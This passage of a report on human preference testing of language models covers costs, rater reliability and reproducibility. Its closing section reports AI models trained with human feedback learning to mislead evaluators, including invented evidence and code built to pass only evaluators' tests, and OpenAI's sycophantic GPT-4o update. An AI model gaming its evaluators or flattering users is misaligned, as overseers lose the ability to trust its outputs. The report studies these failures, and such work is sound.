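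Lee found close contests in other fields too. On BigCodeArena, where people compare programs and can run them, 27 of 66 pairs of models (41%) were close. That figure is less reliable because a pair needed only ten decisive votes to qualify. With ten votes the standard error is 16 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a margin of 0.05 from one of 0.20.

A more hopeful claim in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* is that carefully chosen prompts make differences easier to detect by enlarging the margins. The paper bases this on a comparison of Arena, where visitors write their own prompts, with MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set. Lee's own figures slightly favor the opposite conclusion.

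| Position among the pairs | Arena margin (34 pairs) | MT-Bench margin (15 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 0.082 | 0.047 |
| Lowest quarter | 0.190 | 0.187 |
| Median | 0.321 | 0.285 |

MT-Bench's margins are smaller than Arena's at every point. At the lowest tenth, the formula gives 1,175 judgments for MT-Bench and 395 for Arena. But the samples are too small to show that fixed prompts reduce the margin. The 95% interval for the margin at the lowest tenth is 0.057 to 0.186 for Arena and 0.007 to 0.230 for MT-Bench. The two sets of pairs also may not contain the same models, so even a real gap might be due to the models rather than the prompts.

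Lee reports that differences were easier to detect on MT-Bench in repeated samples of 50 and 100 judgments. But the number of samples suggests this analysis included over 100 Arena pairs, far more than the 34 in the table, so the result doesn't resolve the contradiction.

The remaining factor is lower variance between prompts. For pairs of models that appeared in both sources, the new model's win rate varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on MT-Bench. This difference may be partly an artefact of the number of votes per prompt. Nearly every Arena prompt had one vote, so its win rate was either 0 or 100%, and the Arena figure includes all the disagreement between voters. MT-Bench had several verdicts per prompt, and averaging them removes some of that disagreement.

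Lower variance between prompts increases a test's power only when researchers collect several judgments on each prompt, because it makes judgments on the same prompt less correlated. If each judgment uses a new prompt, power depends only on the overall margin and the number of judgments. A laboratory that switches to a curated prompt set therefore can't assume that it will need fewer judgments.

### Can researchers manage with fewer?

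Researchers can also concentrate judgments on the types of prompt, such as coding or letter writing, where they are most informative, but Lee proves a limit on what this can gain. Suppose letters make up half of the prompts but get a tenth of the judgments. If the models differ only in their letters, the test will probably miss the difference. Researchers who don't know where a difference lies get the best protection against the worst case by giving each type a share of judgments equal to its share of prompts. No other plan, even one that changes as verdicts arrive, can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Concentrating judgments also doesn't help when all types of prompt separate the models about equally well.

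A theorem that holds only up to a constant factor doesn't rule out a plan that halves the number of judgments. That saving would matter in practice, so Lee's experiments are important too. They tested a two-stage plan that samples every type of prompt, then assigns the remaining judgments to the types with the largest apparent margins. In simulations, it did better than proportional sampling when a few types contained most of the difference, but worse when the difference was evenly spread, because the first stage used up judgments without any benefit.

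On real votes from Arena, the plan brought no improvement on average. On MT-Bench, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1%. Such a plan can show that the models differ on certain types of prompt, but a developer usually wants to know how they compare on the whole mix, and a model that wins on those types may lose on the rest.

Avoiding ties is a more modest aim. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, used the probabilities that two models assigned to their own words to estimate how much their answers differed, and ranked the most different pairs first. In the top fifth of the list, ties were 54% less common than in a random selection for two sizes of Google's Flan-T5 model, and 22% less common for two sizes of another model, Dolly. The reductions were smaller for models from different families. In one such case, the better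 of two measures cut ties by about 10%.

If a developer's tie rate fell from 30% to 14%, about 1,220 judgments would yield as many non-tied results as 1,500 did before. That is a useful saving for a team comparing versions of its own model, whose word probabilities it can read. However, Boubdir and colleagues acknowledge that the selection over-represents prompts on which the models behave differently. The test therefore no longer measures how often users would notice an improvement, and the margin may differ from the one on ordinary prompts.

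Larger savings are possible when the goal is to count the prompts on which one model wins with more than a set probability. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, had two models answer 80 MT-Bench prompts repeatedly and chose the next prompt according to where the remaining uncertainty was greatest. This took less than half as many answers as treating all prompts equally, because a prompt needs no more answers once its win probability is clearly above or below the threshold. An overall win rate has no such threshold, so the saving doesn't carry over directly.

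Researchers may also be tempted to stop collecting judgments as soon as the result is significant. If they check five times at equal intervals and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. Some statistical methods allow early checks without raising this chance, but researchers have to choose one before the test begins.

### From judgments to money

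A crowd judgment costs about 30 cents at AlpacaFarm's prices ($242 for a model's 805 comparisons). The table applies that rate to the sample sizes above and adds an expert test in which each comparison takes an hour, at an assumed $100 per hour.

| Preference margin | Decisive judgments | Crowd, about $0.30 each | Experts, $100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 21 | $6 | $2,100 |
| 0.10 | 263 | $79 | $26,300 |
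| 0.05 | 1,051 | $316 | $105,100 |
| 0.02 | 6,570 | $1,975 | $657,000 |

The crowd price assumes that raters read quickly. Dubois and colleagues paid a median of $21 an hour, so 30 cents buys about 50 seconds. They limited their models' answers to 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 200 words. If two longer answers take five minutes to compare, and the rater earns the $25 an hour that *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) paid through the recruitment site Prolific, each judgment costs about $2.10 and the test for a margin of 0.05 costs about $2,200.

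Screening raters raises the cost. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* asked people which of two jobs takes longer. It gave each participant eight practice pairs with known answers and showed five of the real pairs twice, with the sides swapped. It discarded the data of anyone who got more than one practice pair wrong or contradicted themselves on more than two of the five repeated pairs. If researchers pay everyone and discard a third of the data, each usable judgment costs 50% more. Dubois and colleagues tested 34 candidates with 25 questions each to find 16 raters. That could mean collecting 850 answers before the first real comparison. Evaluating one model takes fewer answers than that, but the same raters can then judge many models.

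Expert pay varies more. Mercor, a company that hires specialists to train and assess AI systems, claimed an average rate of $86 an hour (Fortune, 2026). Its advertised rates ran from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* gives a rough estimate, based on job listings, of an average of $31 an hour in early 2026 for AI trainers across the market, including beginners.

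According to the investment-research site Sacra, contractors receive 60 to 70% of what Mercor's clients spend. If that holds for an average contractor, a client pays $123 to $143 an hour for someone who earns $86, and 1,051 hours would cost between $129,000 and $151,000. The assumed $100 is therefore on the low side for specialists hired through such a company, though a laboratory that recruits its own may pay less.

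An hour per comparison is a realistic estimate for long tasks. Experts needed over an hour for each comparison in Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' *GDPval* (2025), whose tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Raters may have to open spreadsheets, check calculations and read the reference files before they can say which result is better. As developers give AI agents longer jobs, judging the results is likely to take longer too.

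Judging short texts can require experts too. As machine translation improves, the remaining errors become subtler, and Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Prompts* that finding them takes trained annotators, much time and careful quality control. A developer working in several languages will usually have to recruit and screen different experts for each one.

Correlation between a rater's judgments makes expert tests even more expensive, because experts are scarce and each tends to judge many pairs. Twenty experts working ten hours a week each can finish 1,051 one-hour comparisons in a little over five weeks. But with a within-rater correlation of 0.02, those comparisons provide only as much information as about 520 independent ones, and 20 experts can never provide the equivalent of more than 1,000, however many pairs they judge. A panel of 50 could provide the equivalent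 of the required 1,051 independent comparisons, but would need about 1,780 comparisons, costing $178,000.

Finding those 50 people also costs money. Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years of experience, a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. If recruiting and training take five paid hours per person, they add another $25,000 to the cost of the comparisons.

A training project usually needs more than one test, because developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and want to know which is best. Testing 20 checkpoints against the predecessor to detect a margin of 0.05 would cost about $6,300 with crowd raters and $2.1 million with experts at $100 a comparison. If none of the 20 were really better, and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one appeared significantly better. Dividing the 5% significance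 level among the 20 tests guards against this, but it raises the number of judgments per checkpoint from 1,051 to about 1,850 and the cost with experts to $3.7 million.

Even well-funded groups have found it impractical to test every model with human raters. Lambert wrote in *Evaluations*, an older post in the Interconnects newsletter, that his employer, the research institute AI2, couldn't afford to. A developer can use a cheaper method to choose one or two checkpoints and have human raters judge only those. The final test then needs prompts that weren't used to make the choice, because when a checkpoint comes first out of 20 on one set of prompts, part of its lead is probably due to luck.

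## Would another team, or other raters, get the same result?

A preference test can give a different result when repeated because a rater judges the same pair differently the next day, new raters have different tastes, or another team can't reconstruct what the first one did. Each of these causes has to be checked separately.

| Question | What varies | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Do the same raters repeat their verdicts? | Attention, mood, position of the answers | Share of repeated pairs that get the same verdict |
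| Do new raters from the same pool agree? | The people | Inter-rater agreement; change in the win rate or ranking |
| Can another team rerun the study? | The people, the software and every detail the description omits | Difference between the old and new scores; share of the original order that recurs |

### Do the same raters repeat their verdicts?

Researchers can check a rater's consistency by showing them some pairs twice, well apart and with the sides swapped. Without the swap, a rater who always picks the left-hand answer would look perfectly consistent.

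Raters' consistency with their own earlier verdicts limits how far they can agree with each other. If a rater gives the same verdict on only 85% of repeated pairs because of occasional slips, two people with identical tastes who slip equally often would also agree on only 85%. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but without repeated pairs nobody can tell how much of the disagreement came from differences in taste and how much from inconsistency.

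Even professional translators are often inconsistent. Song and colleagues looked at errors that appeared in two systems' translations of the same text. Translators who saw one translation at a time marked the same words in both only 26.8% of the time for Chinese to English, and 45.1% for English to German. When they saw the two translations side by side, the rates rose to 67.5% and 78.7%. This shows that scoring answers separately adds noise that a side-by-side test avoids. It doesn't show that the translators would repeat their verdicts a week later, because much of the gain probably came from having both errors in view.

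### Do new raters from the same pool agree?

Raw agreement can be misleading when one model usually wins. Suppose that two raters judge 100 pairs with these results:

| | Rater B picks the new model | Rater B picks the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A picks the new model | 75 | 10 |
| Rater A picks the baseline | 10 | 5 |

They agree on 80 pairs, so raw agreement is 80%. But each picks the new model 85% of the time. If they chose independently at that rate, they would still agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of pairs. Cohen's kappa is therefore only

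(0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.22.

The same 80% agreement gave a kappa of 0.6 in the first section, where the raters picked each side equally often. A low kappa can therefore mean that the raters are careless or that one model is clearly better. Readers need the raw agreement and each model's share of the verdicts to tell which.

Raters who often disagree about single items can still agree about which system is better overall. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, had three professional translators mark errors in each of 15 sets of English-to-German and 13 sets of English-to-Chinese translations. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters rank the systems identically and −1 when one rater's ranking is the reverse of the other's.

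| Agreement between two translators | English to German | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| On a single document | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| On all the documents both had rated | 0.69 | 0.85 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.29 means that two translators ranked about 65% of system pairs in the same order, and 0.85 means about 93%. Averaging over more documents cancels out random disagreements but not lasting differences in taste, which may be why the German translators agreed more on single documents but less overall.

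A study can also lose much of its data because of one unusual rater. Song and colleagues excluded one of their eight Chinese-to-English translators, who had marked far more errors than the others. Three people had judged each segment of text, and the researchers dropped every segment this translator had judged, which reduced the number of segments from 377 to 220.

### Which designs keep a ranking stable?

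Riley and colleagues simulated many smaller studies by sampling from their collection of ratings, and checked which designs gave the same ranking when repeated. They compared simulated studies of the same design two at a time. Two studies agreed if, whenever one found a significant difference between two systems, the other put those systems in the same order, even if its own difference wasn't significant. The stable ranking probability is the proportion of comparisons in which the studies agreed.

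The measure is strict because one reversal among dozens of pairs counts as a failure. Riley and colleagues preferred it to an average correlation because the easy pairs, which nearly every study gets right, dominate the average. A newer method, *STABLEVAL* (2026), measures stability by the correlation between rankings from different subsets of raters, so the same criticism applies.

With only two models, the stable ranking probability is the chance that a repeat favors the same model. If a test has 200 decisive judgments and the true margin is 0.05, an equally large repeat has a 92% chance of favoring the better model but, as the previous section showed, only a 29% chance of finding a significant difference. So a repeat that favors the same model without reaching significance doesn't contradict the original. Riley and colleagues also tried a version of the probability that required significance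 in both studies, and it was consistently near zero.

Their clearest finding is that the same rater should judge all the systems' answers to an item. This roughly doubled stability for English to German compared with assigning translations freely. For example, a lenient rater might deduct 1.0 points from a typical translation and a harsh one 1.5. If the lenient rater happens to judge 60% of system A's translations and 40% of system B's, and the harsh rater judges the rest, A loses 1.2 points on average and B loses 1.3, even if they are equally good. That 0.1-point gap is a serious error because six of the 15 sets of German translations lay within 0.20 points of each other.

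Giving each rater the same number of translations from every system removes this error, but it usually worked less well than having one rater judge every system's translation of a given document. A rater may be stricter about some types of text than others, and comparing the systems on the same document cancels out that difference too.

A side-by-side test of two models has this protection automatically, because the same rater sees both responses to a prompt. A developer who compares several checkpoints with a baseline has to give all the comparisons for a prompt to the same rater to get it.

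Riley and colleagues also found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. This agrees with the calculation in the previous section, which favored new prompts over repeated verdicts. They didn't recommend a specific number of items, because the right balance between reliability and cost depends on the project.

Riley and colleagues found mixed evidence on how to divide the work among raters. Equal shares gave more stable rankings for German, but concentrating the work on a few raters did so for Chinese. They still recommend equal shares, along with clear instructions and training to reduce differences between raters. Another reason to avoid concentrating the work is that a ranking can be stable simply because the same few people keep deciding it. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a more stable ranking could be further from the true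 one.

The simulations probably overstate how reproducible a study would be with new raters. Each translation had only three ratings, so two simulated studies of the same document would often use the same person's rating. The overstatement matters less when comparing study designs. All the raters were experts who regularly did this work, and beginners may behave differently.

### Do different groups prefer different models?

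People recruited from the same pool may agree with each other and still disagree with people outside it. Prolific, the recruitment company, tested this in its HUMAINE project. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to fill 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and sent at least three messages to two anonymous models at once, then picked a winner or a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities. The initial release, described in Prolific's *HUMAINE*, covered 27 models and 21,352 sets of verdicts, and the paper covers 28 models.

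Preferences differed most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it was fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

Some of this movement is due to chance. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so the average model appeared in about 130 to 190 of them. Its win rate therefore has a standard error of about four percentage points, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart. But chance should affect the ethnic and political groups about as much as the age groups, so it can't easily explain why the shifts were twice as large for age.

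It is less clear that the age groups have different tastes, because participants chose their own topics and older people may simply have asked about different things. Prolific plans to study how topics and demographic differences interact. Having every group judge the same saved answers would show whether tastes differ, but participants could no longer judge answers to their own questions.

Prolific's two accounts differ in emphasis. In its initial release, Prolific described the group differences as too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking, while Petrova and colleagues argue that a single ranking is insufficient. They work for Prolific, which sells access to the kind of carefully selected participants they favor, but they have published the data, so others can check the analysis.

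Both accounts can be right, because a model with a large lead can lose some support and stay first. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall with a probability of 95.6%. A developer comparing a model with its predecessor rarely has such a lead. Suppose that younger raters prefer the new model 58% of the time and older ones 46%. An evenly split panel gives 52%, one with 80% younger raters gives 55.6%, and one with 80% older raters gives 48.4%. Two careful teams could reach opposite conclusions because they recruited in different places.

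Results also depend on the question raters answer. Participants called a tie in 10% of judgments of the overall winner, but in 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. Prolific suggests that the leading models may have reached a similar standard of safety, or that the question didn't apply to many of the conversations. It's impossible to tell these explanations apart without a "not applicable" option. Either way, ties raise the cost of a test, because collecting 1,051 decisive judgments takes about 1,170 judgments in total at a 10% tie rate and about 3,000 at 65%.

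### Can another team rerun the study?

Another team usually can't reproduce a result from the published description alone. ReproHum, a project involving about 20 research groups, aimed to find out what makes human evaluations of language systems repeatable. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project ran short of studies to repeat. Its researchers searched two leading publications for papers from 2018 to 2022, then removed those that would have cost over $2,000 in rater payments, those that needed specialists such as doctors, and some that contained no suitable evaluation.

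| Stage | Papers remaining |
|---|---|
| Found by the search | 177 |
| Suitable and affordable | 116 |
| Author replied | 45 |
| Author supplied enough information to continue | 20 |
| Full details obtained for at least one experiment | 15 |

Public information was enough to repeat fewer than 5% of the 116 studies. Even after months of correspondence, the team had full details for only 13%. The number of participants was unclear in 59 of the 116 papers, the type of participant in 37, and the number of judgments in 15. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that, among experiments from a 2019 conference, 34% omitted the number of ratings per item and 28% omitted the number of raters.

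Authors who replied but couldn't help had most often been graduate students who had since moved on and hadn't kept their files. Some commercial research groups withheld information for business reasons.

Belz and colleagues then chose six experiments to repeat and began to find errors in them. By the time they published, only one of the six appeared sound. A year later Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024), in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, reported flaws in every experiment that the project had selected. The errors that the two papers describe include:

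- showing raters the wrong system's outputs
- failing to shuffle the items because of a programming mistake
- publishing figures that didn't match the data
- barring raters who failed an attention check but keeping the work they had already done
- resolving disagreements by using the verdict of a favored rater.

Such errors make a failed replication hard to interpret. If the original team showed raters the wrong outputs, a second team that shows the right ones will probably get a different result, and the second result is more trustworthy.

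Six experiments are too few to estimate how common errors are across the field. The sample may even be better than average, because the researchers who ran these experiments were unusually helpful, and those who kept poor records were less likely to be included.

### How did the results shift?

ReproHum changed its plan from copying each original experiment exactly to correcting and standardising it, and asked two laboratories to run each one. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight repeats of six studies, in what is probably the last round of the series. The laboratories used mostly unpublished details and files from the original authors, so the results show how well a study repeats with its authors' help, which is easier than repeating it from the paper alone.

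Belz and colleagues measure the change in scores with a coefficient of variation. They first shift the scale to start at zero. For one original study and one repeat, the coefficient is then almost exactly the difference between the two scores as a percentage of their average. For example, average scores of 4.71 and 3.85 on a scale from 1 to 5 become 3.71 and 2.85, which differ by 0.86 and average 3.28, so the coefficient is 26%. They call values up to about 10% good, from 10% to about 30% medium, and higher ones poor.

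| What raters judged | Raters in the original | Pairs of systems in the original order | Mean coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of four summaries | 7 | 6 of 6 | 1.1 |
| Which of two paraphrases keeps the meaning (two repeats) | Unknown | 6 of 6; 6 of 6 | 4.8; 5.1 |
| Readability of questions about children's stories, 1 to 5 | 5 | 3 of 3 | 25.9 |
| Whether a restyled sentence keeps its meaning, 0 to 100 | 6 | 6 of 15 | 29.9 |
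| Better of two summaries (two repeats) | 4 | 1 of 1; 0 of 1 | 43.5; 23.3 |
| Whether a scientific definition contains an error | 2 | 1 of 3 | 58.7 |

Five of the eight repeats reproduced the original order of the systems completely. The worst failures were in the studies of restyled sentences and definitions. In the study of restyled sentences, the system that originally scored highest, with 90 out of 100, scored 46 in the repeat and came last. In the study of definitions, both original raters found errors in 16% of one system's definitions and 67% of another's, while the new raters put the figures at 57% and 54%.

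The paraphrase study is a good model for a preference test. Arvan and Parde (2025), in *ReproHum*, ran one of its two repeats. Raters saw a question and two rewordings of it from different models, and picked the one that better kept the meaning. Three people judged each of 200 questions for each pair of models, which made 3,600 verdicts in all. Arvan and Parde used Prolific instead of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, recruited from four countries instead of two, and paid about $15 an hour instead of $10.50. The published scores translate into these win rates against the other three models:

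| Model | Original | Repeat in Heidelberg | Repeat in Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 79.0% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Separator | 47.0% | 48.5% | 50.7% |
| Latent BoW | 44.0% | 45.5% | 43.3% |
| DiPS | 30.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |

The ranking was the same each time, but win rates moved by up to 3.7 percentage points. A shift that large would not erase VAE's lead, though it could reverse the result for a new model that had won with 52%. Individual raters often disagreed. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.539 in Chicago, which corresponds to raw agreement of about 77%.

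The contest in the summary study was close. The average ranks imply that the system MemSum won 59.5% of comparisons in the original, 53% in one repeat and 48.5% in the other. The original had only 63 to 67 items. If each had one judgment, the standard error is about six points, so the original result wasn't significant and chance could easily account for all three figures, even though only one repeat agrees with the original about which system is better.

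The coefficient is misleading here because it is lower for the repeat that reversed the order of the two systems than for the one that confirmed it. This may be because raters tied the two summaries in about 40% of cases in the confirming repeat, but in only about 5% in the original and the other repeat. The extra ties changed both systems' scores without changing which was ahead. For a developer choosing between two models, the win rate and its confidence interval are more useful than the coefficient.

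Belz and colleagues also look for patterns across 26 results from 2023 to 2025. These results don't show that comparisons repeat better than direct scores. The median coefficient, where lower is better, is 20.5 for the 11 comparisons and 18.2 for the ten sets of direct scores. Comparisons have the better average, 16.4 against 23.1, but two very poor results account for much of that gap.

The pattern for the number of raters is stronger. Thirteen of the 14 results from studies with at least seven raters had a coefficient below 23, while eight of the 12 from studies with fewer raters were above 25. This fits the earlier calculation that individual raters' habits don't average out in a small panel, although the studies with more raters may also have asked simpler questions.

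### Raters who consult a chatbot

When a team repeats an old study today, raters can paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice, which they couldn't do when the original study was run. If any do, some of the judgments that the researchers pay for and report as human come from an LLM.

Agreement figures would hardly show that some raters were passing on a chatbot's verdicts. Suppose 30% of raters do this with the same chatbot, always agreeing with one another, and every other pair of raters agrees 73% of the time. Overall agreement rises only to about 75%. Now suppose people have no preference between two models, but the chatbot picks the new one 60% of the time. The new model's win rate becomes 53%, and this false improvement would usually be statistically significant in a test with 3,000 decisive judgments. A second team recruiting from the same site might well get the same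 result.

Ordinary checks are a poor defence against raters using chatbots, because a chatbot will probably pass an attention check with an obvious answer. HUMAINE used a language model to detect one-word messages, repeated pasting and other signs of low effort, and removed participants after three warnings. This affected less than 1.6% of the sample. That figure measures visible carelessness but is weak evidence of how many participants had help from a chatbot, since a chatbot can write long and varied messages.

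The ReproNLP results contain one indirect piece of evidence on whether raters copy their answers from chatbots. Where repeats disagreed with the original, Belz and colleagues had several language models judge the same items. For the scientific definitions, the models ranked the three systems in the same order as the original raters, but the new raters did not. The original study appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so its raters can't have agreed with the models because they consulted ChatGPT. The new raters could have consulted a chatbot, but their verdicts were quite different from the models', so copying is an unlikely explanation for the result in this case. However, this was a panel of two people, and anonymous crowd workers who earn more by finishing quickly are probably more tempted to copy.

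Supervising raters is the surest protection. Popp and colleagues had participants work in reserved offices, on a laptop connected to a large screen that the researchers could watch. This is practical for 20 people but not for thousands online. A cheaper check is to have a small supervised group judge some of the same pairs and compare the resulting win rate with the crowd's.

### Recording the details

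To address missing information, *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) provides a form that researchers fill in for each experiment. Its questions are multiple-choice where possible so that others can compare studies. Among other things, the form covers how many people took part, which responses they could give, whether they compared answers or scored them one at a time, and whether they judged an answer alone, against the input or against an outside source. The ReproHum laboratories complete a version of it before they start.

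A form works only if the answers are specific. Belz and colleagues found in 2023 that authors could believe they had covered every item when their descriptions still allowed several readings. They suggest asking an outsider to complete the form from the paper, which quickly shows where the description runs out. For a side-by-side test, the outsider would need at least:

- the prompts and the exact answers that raters saw
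- the instructions, the screening test and a copy of the rating page
- where the raters came from, what they earned and how many pairs each judged
- the rules for ties, for shuffling and for excluding raters
- every verdict, with a code for the rater and the position of each answer.

Arvan and Parde couldn't compare agreement among their raters with agreement among the original ones, because the original raters' responses were no longer available. With access to each rater's verdicts, another team can also recount ties or correct for raters' habits without collecting new data.

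A datasheet records what researchers intended to do, so it doesn't prevent errors such as a program loading the wrong file. To reduce such errors, Thomson and colleagues recommend trial runs, better testing of code, and registering the plan in advance. In *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, Thomson and Belz (2024) define the whole sequence of steps beforehand so that software can carry out some or all of them. Another team could then run the same steps instead of reconstructing them from a description.

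None of this will happen without an incentive. In *Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation Experiments*, Reiter (2024) blames a research culture that puts too little emphasis on careful experiments, and would begin by changing how journals review papers. That may work for universities, but a company that announces a new model in a blog post doesn't go through peer review.

### Tests of commercial models

Tests of commercial models are harder to repeat, and better record-keeping can't fully solve this. Companies may withhold prompts because they contain customers' private requests, or because developers could train on a published test set. Companies also withdraw old versions of their models, sometimes including the baseline in a published test.

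| What is missing | What another team can still do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Test the models on its own prompts | Whether a different result comes from the prompts or the raters |
| The model version | Have new raters judge the saved answers | How the model would answer other prompts |
| Details of raters and instructions | Recruit its own raters and write new instructions | Whose preferences the original result described |

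Saved answers are the most valuable of these. The two laboratories could repeat the 2021 paraphrase study years later because its authors still had the outputs. If a company publishes its prompts and answers, rather than only a win rate, outsiders can recheck raters' preferences long after the models are no longer available.

Studies by researchers outside the companies can also be hard to repeat exactly. HUMAINE reached its models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and used the default settings. Anyone can reanalyse its published data, but new conversations may run on different model versions or settings. An LLM judge that runs on a commercial service can change too.

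Few researchers mention reproducibility risks in their papers. *What Limits Us?* (2026), an analysis of the limitations that authors report, found that 181 papers, or 1.13%, acknowledged a gap in reproducibility. Its example is a team that used GPT-4 and warned that changes to the service could make the results hard to reproduce. Since ReproHum found that fewer than 5% of studies were repeatable from public information, the 1.13% figure suggests that most authors either don't notice the problem or don't report it.

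A company that can't release its prompts can still have held-out raters from a different firm judge the same saved answers, and publish both win rates with the rating instructions and the number of raters in each group. This would cost about as much as the original test. It wouldn't reveal whether the choice of prompts was biased. To check that, an outsider would need access to the prompts under a confidentiality agreement.

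## Does a preference win show that a model is better aligned?

There is a simple argument that it does. A model is aligned if it does what people want, and people are the best judges of what they want. If they understand two answers and choose the new model's, their choice is direct evidence that the new model is better aligned. OpenAI's team reasoned roughly this way in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The team aimed to build models that act as users intend, which it took to mean being helpful, honest and harmless, and used raters' preferences as its main measure.

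The argument is hard to dismiss for poems and letters, where nobody has a better general measure of whether an answer is what someone asked for. But it assumes that raters can see the errors in an answer, that they reward what matters, and that the answers in the test show how the model behaves elsewhere.

### Can raters see the errors?

Raters often miss factual errors, especially in confident answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, researchers gave five models hidden instructions to write in different tones. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice. Crowd raters, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked the errors in each answer. The researchers checked 300 of the answers for factual errors themselves.

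| Tone requested | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd raters reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. It is unclear whether assertive answers contained more errors, because the researchers checked only about 60 answers for each tone, which makes their figures uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and they concede that their labels weren't strictly unbiased. It is much clearer that the crowd missed most errors, since even in answers with no special tone it reported them at about a fifth of the researchers' rate. Raters may have missed errors because they worked quickly. They earned £0.60 per pair and typically over £13 an hour, so they usually spent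 less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

Raters also tended to give assertive answers higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may also sound more confident, so this doesn't prove that tone raised the scores. But training a model on such scores could make it more convincing without making it more accurate.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens, using two tasks with answer keys. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program. People judged whether the models' work was correct on 250 questions per task, both before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They saw one answer at a time, without knowing which version had written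 it, and had three minutes for a passage or ten for a program. They could run the programs on their own test cases.

The researchers trained the passage model in two ways, once with a reward model based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and once with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple cases.

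| | Passages, reward from similar verdicts | Passages, reward from Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in answers that people judged correct | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The training barely changed how often the models were right, yet people approved of their work more often. Evaluators used the full three minutes on passages from both the trained and untrained models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the higher approval. On passages, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On programming problems, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read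 but passed the tests people were likely to try. One of its programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, accuracy improved and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

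Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about current side-by-side tests. The models were small (about 7 billion parameters) and far weaker than today's. More capable models make fewer mistakes, though the remaining ones may be harder to find. The evaluators also judged one answer at a time, whereas in a side-by-side test, a disagreement between the two answers can alert a rater that one is wrong. That doesn't help when both are wrong, and the acceptance rates in the table come from questions that both versions got wrong.

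The figures for programs give a rough idea of how much this could distort a win rate. Suppose that the old and new models each write faulty programs 30% of the time. Raters never reject a sound program, and they choose at random unless they have found a fault in just one of the two. They find 70.4% of the old model's faults and 52.1% of the new model's, so they see faults in 21.1% of the old model's programs and 15.6% of the new model's. The new model's win rate is then

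0.5 + (0.211 − 0.156) / 2 = 52.7%,

although it is no better. It could write faulty programs 40% of the time and still draw level. Collecting more judgments doesn't correct this error. It only makes the false improvement look more certain.

### Do people reward what matters?

People can also prefer an answer that is bad for them, even when they understand it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* calls a model sycophantic when it single-mindedly pursues people's approval, for instance by exploiting evaluators' quirks instead of giving better answers.

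OpenAI published two accounts of the problem. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes it to a focus on short-term feedback, which led the model to give supportive but disingenuous answers. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training and testing in more detail. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

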